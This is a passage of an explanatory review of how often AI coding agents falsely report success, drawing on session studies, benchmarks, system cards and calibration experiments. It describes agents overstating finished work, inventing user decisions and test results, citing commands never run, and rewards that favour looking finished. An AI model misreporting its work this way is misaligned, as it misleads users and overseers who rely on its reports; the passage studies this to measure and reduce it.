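With several of the more common kinds of false claim, though, the result can look to a user as if the code hasn't changed. In r7420, the user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent updated a separate form, checked that the project still built, and said everything was in place. The page itself still had text fields, so a user who opened it would have seen no difference. Checking for changed files would not have exposed the problem, because the agent had changed the code for the other form.

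Overstated success probably makes up less than 69% of all unfaithful claims, because users are more likely to notice that a feature still doesn't work than to notice a miscount or a wrong explanation. Yang and colleagues also left out 56 claims because they couldn't tell from the records what had happened.

### What a false claim costs the user

Yang and colleagues traced 286 of these cases from the false report to the last step that dealt with the problem. In the median case, the user wrote three more messages, the agent made 19 more tool calls, and the recorded response and execution time was less than six minutes. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because some cases took much longer, with the slowest tenth exceeding 32 minutes. These times leave out the gaps between an agent's reply and the user's next message, when users were reading, testing and typing.

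In the pull-request case, the extra messages went toward fixing conflicts that the user had pointed out. The agent first tried uploading to the branch name it expected, but the pull request didn't change. It eventually worked out that it had been uploading to the wrong copy of the project, uploaded the work to the right one, and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Excluding the first complaint in each case, the share was still 31%. Users may have been reacting to the software, which often still didn't work, as well as to the false report.

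These costs apply only to false claims that someone caught. In case r4587, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check it relied on was for the old version, which was still running. The new version had not begun to build. A user who believed the report would have carried on with an unrepaired service.

### What developers object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. About 5,800 sessions came from SWE-chat and the rest from logs that developers had exported with SpecStory. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed the episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In a second pass, it discarded episodes that the conversation didn't support, keeping 16,118 of 29,896. Two human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be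 genuine.

In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming success too early. The only more common complaints were that the agent had broken an explicit instruction (38.33%) and that it had misread what the developer wanted (26.95%). In over a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, typically by saying that it had met a requirement when it hadn't.

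The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not sessions. It represents about 3,640 episodes, or fewer than 18 per 100 sessions. Because one session can contain several episodes, fewer than 18% of sessions had any. By comparison, Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful report in at least 162 of the 500 sessions they sampled (32%), although they checked only one report per session.

Developers therefore seem to let many unfaithful claims pass, either because they don't notice them or because the errors are too small to mention. The comparison is rough because the two sets of sessions differ. The studies also overlap, since Yang and colleagues found their challenged claims by starting from 1,221 of the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues had identified.

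Between February 2025 and April 2026, misreporting made up a growing share of the complaints. Agents did not necessarily misreport more often, because the total number of complaints per user message fell over the same period. Part of the growth may also come from a change in the data, which include more command-line sessions in the later months. Misreporting makes up a larger share of complaints about command-line tools such as Claude Code (26.66%) than about agents built into a code editor (20.36%). The share also rose within each group, but not by a statistically significant amount.

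### Failures presented as success

Real sessions rarely include an independent check of whether the task succeeded. Benchmarks do, so researchers can count how many failed runs ended with a claim of success.

Advani examined 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark. A run counted as a failure if the database didn't end up in the required state. A simple text search sorted the agents' closing messages. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" pointed to a false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human pointed to an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. Human reviewers agreed with the search in 91.5% of the 200 cases they checked.

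| Area | Runs | Failures | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The low telecom figure is based on 15 false successes. It fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when the customer can check the result, but Advani cautions that the telecom tasks may also differ from the others in other ways. The rate also varied greatly by model. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The two Claude models from late 2025 did so in about 30 to 35%.

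Advani's highest figure comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated versions of apps such as Spotify, Venmo and Amazon. At the end of a run, the agent can record its status as "success" or "fail", and a program checks what it actually did, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the agent's wording. The agent had recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status.

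That number comes from tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all several generations old. The 1,879 runs cover only two of the four agent designs, because the other two recorded a success whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. Advani also excluded 3,120 runs that stopped without recording any status. If all of these came from the two designs and were counted as failures without a false claim, the share would drop to about 29%.

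In many of the false successes, the agent had read a lot of data and changed nothing. It might look through a user's payment history several times, or list the songs the user had liked, and then record the task as done. Agents that honestly recorded a failure had more often tried to make a change, such as placing an order, and tried again when it didn't work. AppWorld therefore has many examples of agents reporting finished work without having changed anything, which is rare among Yang and colleagues' cases. The models' age may explain part of the difference. A coding request also usually calls for an edit, while some AppWorld tasks mostly involve looking things up.

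### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Among the failed AppWorld runs, the share with a false claim of success fell as the tasks got harder, from 88.2% at the easiest of three difficulty levels to 76.0% at the second and 70.1% at the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely recorded a success stopped sooner than those that recorded a failure, after an average of 23 calls to the apps compared with 37. On the hardest tasks they stopped later, after 51 calls compared with 34.

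This seems to clash with what some heavy users of coding agents observe. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that overselling is more common and more visible in its author's work because the tasks are often very difficult or hard to check. It also describes the problem as less bad in Codex than in Anthropic's products.

Both observations can be right, because Advani's percentages are shares of failed runs. Suppose agents fail 10% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. At the AppWorld rates, about 9 of every 100 easy runs and 35 of every 100 hard runs would end in a false claim. Someone who gives agents mostly hard tasks would see far more false claims, even though agents are more likely to report success after failing an easy task than after failing a hard one.

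An independent developer's experiment with very small tasks found false claims of success in more than half the runs. Two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, each tried four tasks in a web browser 20 times. After each run, a program checked the page against a condition that the developer had fixed in advance and not shown to the agent. The table shows how many of the 20 runs failed even though the agent reported success.

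| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to a website | 0 | 0 |
| Reach a set number of elements on a page | 18 | 20 |
| Use controls that change as the page updates | 20 | 19 |
| Delete elements until one is left | 12 | 2 |

In total, 91 of the 160 runs ended with a false report of success, and none ended with an admission of failure. Five of Mistral Small's deletion runs hit the step limit before reaching any conclusion. But when the developer deliberately broke the login session halfway through, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs, because the login page had visibly come back. In the earlier runs, nothing on the page showed that the count was wrong.

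In 34 of 89 runs of the login task, an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, logged in correctly, took the "Logout" link as a sign of success, and then clicked it. This logged the agent out, and it cited the "Login" link that reappeared as proof that it was logged in.

The experiment is small, it tests browsing rather than coding, and its models are far weaker than the best current ones. Because the agents were not given the exact condition for success, some may also have misunderstood the task and reported success by mistake. The experiment is still useful evidence that false reports can be the usual outcome even on a tiny task.

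### Success according to the agent's own records

An agent can also report success on failed work without contradicting anything it has seen. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agent received a written request and a few example cases to practise on. The researchers then tested the finished product on cases the coding agent had never seen.

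The products were mostly poor, and the 50 attempts to build a new agent from scratch averaged 11.2 points out of 100. But when the researchers compared the final reports with the coding agents' own records, they found that only 6 of 42 reports on new agents, and 3 of 19 on improved ones, claimed a completion that the records contradicted. The records didn't contradict any report that admitted partial failure.

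The difference comes largely from what the coding agents could see. Eleven of the attempts to build a new agent scored at least 90 on the practice cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. A report that such a product passes its practice cases is true, and nothing in the coding agent's records shows that it fails the hidden ones. Advani, by contrast, counted a claim as false whenever the outcome was wrong, even if the agent had seen no sign of it. A study that compares claims with outcomes will therefore usually find more false claims than one that compares them with the agent's records.

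The agents that the coding agents modified also made false claims. In 13 of 33 completed jobs that added features to an existing agent, the modified agent reported outcomes that did not match its own logs or data. One agent meant to update documentation left four of the five required sections empty in every hidden test, yet reported every run as complete.

### Why 1.8%, 37% and 76% don't conflict

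The lowest figure is 1.8%, the share of coding sessions in which researchers found severe overselling. They had Claude Opus 5 read 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from their own work, and defined overselling as messages that would give the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence available to the agent would.

A case was severe only if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live, or the behaviour was blatant, such as inventing a test result. A claim that the agent had some basis for did not count as blatant. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against every severe verdict and could overturn it.

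In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask the user 16 questions about a planned feature, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned an empty answer each time. The agent wrote down a specific decision for every question as if the user had made it, and saved the list for other agents to follow. In a milder case, an agent added a menu link to a page that required a login. It couldn't open the page but listed the link among what it had verified. The researchers counted this as overselling, but as borderline rather than severe. Yang and colleagues would probably have called the claim unfaithful, so it could count towards a figure like their 37% but not towards the 1.8%.

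The main figures differ both in what they count and in the total they divide by.

| Evidence | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by Claude Opus 5 | Sessions with severe overselling | 8,600 sessions | 1.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with any unfaithful claim | 435 reports | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Complaints about misreported work | 16,118 complaints | 22.6% |
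| Advani, tau2-bench | Runs with a false claim of success | 1,730 failed runs | 35.6% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | Runs with a false claim of success | 9,876 runs, failed or not | 6.2% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Runs with a false claim of success | 1,879 failed runs with a status | 75.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, AgentSWE | Reports of completion that the agent's records contradict | 61 final reports | 14.8% |

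The two tau2-bench rows describe the same 616 runs. Those runs make up more than a third of the failures but only one in 16 of all runs, because the agents succeeded most of the time.

The three headline figures could all be true of the same work, as an invented example shows. Suppose agents complete 1,000 sessions with one report each, and the work fails in 200 of them. If the agents claim success in 76% of the failures, 152 reports contain a false success claim. Another 218 reports contain a smaller error, such as a wrong count, mostly in sessions where the code works. In total, 370 reports, or 37%, contain an unfaithful claim. If 18 of those claims are blatant or have serious consequences, the rate of severe cases is 1.8%.

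None of the three headline figures measures how likely an agent's claim of success is to be wrong, but the tau2-bench data allow an estimate. Assuming that agents also claimed success in every run that succeeded, 8,762 runs ended with such a claim, and 616 of those claims, or 7%, were false. The share was 11 to 12% in the airline and retail areas and under half a percent in telecom. This share depends heavily on how often the agent fails. An agent that almost always succeeds can report every failure as a success, and its claims will still nearly always be true.

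### Developers' own figures

Companies also test their models for false reports and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents on abilities and risks that accompany new models. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one test measures how often a model gives a dishonest account of a failed coding session. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026, did so 65.2% of the time, and Fable 5 4.6% of the time.

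Because the test uses failed sessions, its results are more comparable to Advani's figures than to the 37% from Yang and colleagues. The drop is a factor of 14 in less than half a year. If it carries over to ordinary use, the 37% may already be too high for the newest models. Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses in the part of SWE-chat that Tang and colleagues analysed, and those sessions date from January to April 2026, before Fable 5 existed.

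The same card suggests that the problem may not have gone away. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 886 real sessions in which its own staff had used Mythos 5, and described six recurring kinds of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Both behaviors can lead to unfaithful reports, though the list of failures doesn't show how often they occur.

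Newer models aren't always more honest, either. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. That test differs from a work report, where usually nobody has asked the agent to say anything untrue.

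## Can a model tell whether its own work is correct?

Detecting a failure is different from reporting it. Researchers test whether a model can detect its own failures by comparing its stated confidence with the actual results.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. But a coding agent's success depends on a long series of edits and commands rather than a single answer. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested whether agents could predict their success on whole coding runs, and the results were much worse.

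### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so that work it rates at 80% is correct 80% of the time. It has good discrimination if it gives successes higher confidence than failures. An agent can be well calibrated without having good discrimination, and vice versa.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the confidence ratings into bins, typically ten of equal width, and find the size of the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin, and 0 is perfect. ECE doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, so many studies also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the overall success rate.

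The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every success has a higher rating than every failure.

The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the rating and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so a lower score is better.

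Suppose three agents each solve 70 out of 100 tasks but rate their work differently.

| How the agent rates its work | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 99% on every success, 95% on every failure | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 90% on 60 tasks, of which it solves 51, and 60% on the other 40, of which it solves 19 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a developer decide which results to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any constant guess that equals the success rate. An agent that reports 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong is far too confident when it fails, but a developer who has seen a few results could sort its work perfectly by rejecting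 everything below 97%.

The agent in the bottom row succeeds on 85% of the 60 tasks rated 90%, a gap of 5 points, and on 47.5% of the 40 tasks rated 60%, a gap of 12.5 points. Weighting each gap by its number of tasks gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 8 points.

Developers can correct poor calibration without changing the model. If work that an agent rated 90% likely to be correct has been correct only 60% of the time, they can read its 90% ratings as 60%. This doesn't improve discrimination, because the order of the ratings stays the same. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration to someone deciding what to check.

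### A hundred hard repairs

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro and had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt each one. A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the chance that the attempt had succeeded. This agent could search the code and read files and the project's history, but it could not run code or tests.

Before the work began, the reviewer had only the task and the project. During the work, it received the record of the run at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and afterwards it received the finished patch. Another reviewer got the same patch and was told to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

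| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average confidence before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average confidence after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average confidence after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

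After finishing the work, all three models expected more than twice as many successes as they achieved. Their ratings also barely separated good patches from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.5 would have rated one of its successful patches above one of its failed patches about 55% of the time.

Models were more often overconfident about failed tasks than underconfident about solved ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks put it below 30%. A high estimate was therefore weak evidence of success.

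Ratings made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ratings made afterwards, even though the reviewer had less information beforehand. The pattern held for all three models, but it could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 had only 27 successes, and the 95% confidence intervals for its AUROC overlap, running from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

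Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from what makes the task hard. One task asked for a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, the reviewer gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, which was finding the browser engine's exact internal name for the setting. After seeing the patch, the reviewer called the logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

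A drop in confidence during a run was no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. This is a rare case of underconfidence, but the estimates fell slightly further in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). A harness that stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many that were going to succeed.

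### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered their average confidence by 12 to 15 points. In one case, an agent had to make a new identifier appear in the search results of Open Library, an online book catalogue. Its patch added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch. A standard reviewer found that this matched how the project handled similar identifiers and rated the patch 85% likely to be correct. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that the function building the response still left the field out, and rated the patch 25% likely to be correct. The patch failed. In case r7419, a reviewer that traced a search through the application in the same way might have found the line with pageSize=100.

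Lowering a model's average confidence can improve its calibration without helping to find failures. If a model solves 35% of its tasks and rates them all at 73%, subtracting 12 points from every rating brings the ratings closer to the actual success rate, but they still don't show which patches are bad. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by comparing the drop in confidence on solved and failed tasks.

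| Average drop in confidence | Solved tasks | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the search for bugs just lowered every rating. It cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, while a statistical correction of the ordinary ratings cut it to 0.01. The correction kept the ratings in the same order, so their AUROC is still 0.58, and they are hardly more informative than a constant guess of 35%. For the other two models, the search lowered the ratings of failed patches more than those of good ones. That would help tell the two apart if it holds up, but the samples are small and neither difference is statistically significant. The search also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

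A different model was not reliably better at judging a patch than the model that wrote it. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. Each model was overconfident about its own patches and the other's.

The experiment is a harsh test compared with small everyday tasks. A working agent can normally run the project's tests, which would expose some of the failures these reviewers missed. The tasks were also hard, with solutions averaging 107 changed lines across four files. A model that habitually gives high ratings will look severely overconfident on tasks it usually fails.

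### Rating short functions and work in progress

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models on shorter tasks, and also tested agents that could run code. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were given 1,140 small Python problems and asked to estimate their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the problems they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, while the GPT and Llama models showed no trend.

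The models stayed overconfident even after seeing their own results. In another experiment, they were offered nine contracts in a row, each for one of the Python problems, and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Barkan and colleagues chose the problems so that each model could solve about half of them, but every model still predicted a success rate above 50% by the ninth contract. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more than at the start because they declined more contracts, though they had hardly become better at identifying the problems they could solve.

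The decisions to accept or decline closely followed the stated confidence. This suggests that an agent that gives a failed task a 90% chance of success may also act on that belief, for instance by skipping a further check.

Barkan and colleagues also had agents work on SWE-bench Verified and estimate their chances of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence at first rose faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, so the estimates became better at separating the two groups. Then confidence on the failed tasks caught up, and the estimates separated the groups less well than they had at the start. Asking for one more estimate after the agent had submitted its work significantly improved the estimates of several Sonnet models.

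The Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, while Kaddour's reviewers became less confident as the run went on. This may be because Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent, which had chosen the approach, while Kaddour and colleagues showed an unfinished run to an outside reviewer. Within each experiment, the estimates moved in the same direction whether the run would succeed or fail.

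### Better calibration, similar discrimination

Newer models are much better calibrated. In Rabanser and colleagues' reliability tests, each agent rated its own confidence after finishing. Recent models generally had a smaller calibration error than older ones, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks of tau-bench but mostly got worse on GAIA. Princeton's results site, which includes models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still describes discrimination as stagnant.

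The table shows five of the site's 15 agents, with the site's calibration score converted to ECE.

| Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 44.2% | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 62.2% | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 74.6% | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 80.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Calibration may have improved partly because agents succeed more often, even if they are no better at judging their own work. An agent that always reports 90% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 when it succeeds 30% of the time and 0.1 when it succeeds 80% of the time. The four least accurate agents on the site have ECEs between 0.41 and 0.64, and the four most accurate have ECEs between 0.07 and 0.20.

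Faulty benchmarks also make models look overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the tau-bench tasks with known errors, calibration improved noticeably. An agent that solves a task and says so gets a penalty if the answer key is wrong.

Discrimination, or telling correct work from incorrect work, doesn't improve automatically in this way and could even become harder as models improve. In the EvoWeb tests, Claude Fable 5's applications almost never crashed, but they had wrong values about as often as those of the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If the obvious failures disappear first, the remaining ones look more like successes to both the model and the user.

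### An underconfident model

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested still newer models in *AgentTime*, a paper mainly about whether agents can keep track of time. In preliminary experiments, they asked agents to score their own work from 0 to 100 on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. The true score is the percentage of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passes.

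Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated their work about 20 points too high on average. Their ratings were often around 80 and had little relation to how well each program worked. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, also consistently overrated its work, and gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%.

Claude Opus 5, by contrast, usually rated its work more than 10 points too low, and gave itself 86 on two runs that had scored 99.5 and 96.7. But it was no better than Sol at judging runs that went badly. On php-src, the source code of the PHP programming language, both models recognised that something had gone wrong but guessed a score of around 70, when the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

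Opus 5's low ratings fit a pattern psychologists have found in people, who tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in 11 models on six sets of questions, none of them about code. Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. On the science and reading-comprehension questions, where they did best, all but one model were underconfident.

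To vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die and to state the chance that the guess was close enough. They calculated the true chance from US life tables.

| Guess must be within | Average stated confidence | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The true chance of success rose by 82 points from the hard version to the easy one, but the models' confidence rose by only 46. Confidence that changes too little with difficulty is too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. The ProgramBench results fit this explanation, since Opus 5 scored 96.8% and Sol 82.0%.

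Models also adjust too little for difficulty when they predict their success before starting a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their predictions for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

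On small coding tasks, a strong agent's average confidence may therefore be about right or even too low. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026 on quick edits.

### What a rating is worth on easy tasks

Even if an agent is perfectly calibrated, a developer still has to find its few failures. Suppose an agent solves 95 of 100 small tasks, and the developer has time to check the 20 results with the lowest ratings. The table shows what share of the failures would be among those 20, assuming that the ratings of successes and failures each follow a bell curve of the same width.

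| AUROC | Failures found by checking the lowest-rated 20% |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.55 | 25% |
| 0.65 | 37% |
| 0.75 | 52% |
| 0.86 | 72% |

The agents on the Princeton site have AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.75. If the same held for small coding tasks, picking results by the agents' ratings would be better than picking them at random, but the developer would still miss at least about half of the failures.

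### A hard task or an unlucky attempt

A model's rating of its own work can be informative because it reflects how hard the task is or because it reflects whether this particular attempt went wrong. Agent A always fails the same four tasks out of ten, so it could in principle rate its work perfectly before starting. Agent B has a 60% chance of success on every task, so no rating made in advance could have an AUROC above 0.5, and only evidence from the run itself could help.

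Real agents lie in between, and it seems they could gain a lot by judging difficulty alone. If GLM-5.1 had rated each of the 32 test points in AgentLens at its actual pass rate over the five runs, the AUROC would have been 0.92. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the pass rates come from the same runs that the ratings would have to predict. It is still far above the 0.5 to 0.65 that Kaddour's reviewers achieved on their tasks.

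*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) measured the two abilities separately in Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, on simulated household chores, text adventures and online shopping. At first the model's stated confidence predicted success about as well as chance, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58. Training that rewarded the model when its confidence matched the final outcome raised the AUROCs to between 0.68 and 0.85.

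The trained agent's gain came mostly from recognising, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. It had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is the ability a developer would need when an agent fails at a request it handled well the day before.

Much of the information in a rating given late in a run can be obtained without asking the model. In Hathidara's recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86, and it did at least as well as the trained ratings in two of the three environments. Lin and colleagues also found, in four models with up to 50 steps per run, that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

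### Information that the stated number leaves out

Other methods are better than the model's own rating at telling whether a run succeeded. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates the chance of success after a run by looking up past runs with known outcomes. On AppWorld, where a failed run often looks clean, this gave an average AUROC of 0.86 over four models, against 0.72 for the models' stated confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, its AUROC was 0.78 to 0.85. The method needs a collection of past runs, which a developer starting on a new project won't have.

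A model's internal activity contains some information about whether its work is correct. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, recorded the internal activity of three small open-weight models during short tasks in Bash, SQL and Python, and trained simple classifiers to predict success from it. The best classifier had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84, depending on the model and the kind of task. Predictions based on the probabilities of the model's output tokens reached only 0.45 to 0.70.

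These tasks took at most ten turns, making them some of the smallest in any of the experiments, but the models solved only 23% to 71% of them. A classifier trained on a weak model's frequent mistakes may not work on a strong model's rare ones. Still, the result suggests that poor ratings don't always come from a lack of information. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also supports this, since its experiments trace much of the inflated confidence to a small group of components whose activity doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

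## Why do models claim success falsely?

An agent that can't detect a failure may report success by mistake. But agents have also reported running commands they never ran and cited decisions no user made, which poor self-assessment doesn't explain. False claims come partly from how a model writes its report and partly from the feedback and tools it has while working. The rewards used in training may also contribute.

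### A report is newly written text

The model writes its work report token by token, like any other text, with the log of its actions and their output in its prompt. The harness doesn't compile the report from that log. After a test run prints "225 passed", the model will usually repeat that number, but nothing in the process prevents it from writing a different one.

An agent can describe work that never took place. Explyt, which sells a coding agent, collected public bug reports of this. To run a command, a model has to write it in a format that the harness recognises. In one report from May 2026, Claude Code wrote commands to commit, upload and merge its changes as ordinary text, so the harness ran none of them. In another, the model announced that it had added a note to a file and quoted the note, although its response contained no request to use a tool. Such a statement then becomes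 part of the prompt, and the model's later messages build on it. These are individual complaints, and Explyt didn't try to measure how common such failures are.

Free-running text can also understate success. In a third complaint, Codex committed its changes correctly and then listed the same files as uncommitted. But free-running text is probably not the whole explanation, because it should make false reports of failure a familiar problem too, and overstated success was by far the most common kind among the disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified. Some of that imbalance probably reflects which claims users choose to challenge, and some may come from training text, where a message at the end of a job presumably tends to say the job is done.

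### Feedback on the code but not on the goal

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage sales, stock and staff. They gave an agent requests that came with rules, such as filling two orders for chairs while keeping a gross margin of at least 25%. The agent wrote and ran its own code to carry out the requests, and a separate program compared the company's database with the correct result. The models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

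Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios, but both models did much worse as the researchers added constraints. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right.

One rule allowed purchases only from American vendors. Odoo stores each vendor's country, but the agent's code treated a vendor as American if its name contained a word such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". The code ran without an error. Ivanov and colleagues blame uneven feedback. A wrong field name or a missing library produces an error message, which is added to the prompt, but a purchase from the wrong country produces none, because Odoo rejects only invalid entries. The agent therefore gets many signals about whether its code runs and almost none about whether it has done what the user asked. The edit in the query-limit case raised no error either.

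If this explanation is right, agents should report failure more often when the failure is visible. The browser experiment described earlier fits this prediction, since Mistral Small usually reported a broken login but never reported that a count was wrong. Ivanov and colleagues didn't test the idea by adding feedback to Odoo, and they don't say how many reports were false.

Agents sometimes explain away the feedback they do get. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes a Claude Code agent that started training a model and monitored the log file. The file stopped growing at 12:57 pm. Over the next eight hours the agent checked it at least six times and noted that the timestamp was stuck. The training had crashed, but the agent decided that the output was probably waiting in a buffer, because memory use had gone up.

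### Tools that signal success when nothing happened

When a command finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and 0 conventionally means success. In April 2026, a user of CMake Tools, a Microsoft extension for building and testing programs, reported a bug on GitHub (issue 4915). The Copilot agent had asked for a test by a name that matched nothing, so the test runner, ctest, ran no tests and returned 0. Explyt quotes the user as writing that the agent "then told me that all tests pass."

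A maintainer explained that ctest returns 0 both when tests pass and when none match, so the extension reported success in either case and the agent couldn't tell which had happened. The maintainers fixed the extension, not the model. The problem is much older than coding agents. Wojniak (2015), in *Add command line flag to force ctest to exit with non-zero code*, complained that ctest printed "No tests were found" and still returned 0. A person would probably notice that message, but an agent that receives only the pass/fail result can't.

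Misleading tools probably account for a small share of false claims. Yang and colleagues attributed 21 of their 339 claims (6%) to a misreported check, and the tool wasn't always at fault. The agent that announced "All clean" had run a command that filtered the code checker's output, leaving only the line with the number of files checked.

### Rewards for looking finished

After a model has learned from text, its developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the grader can't distinguish attempts that succeed from attempts that only appear to, training can't favour the ones that succeed.

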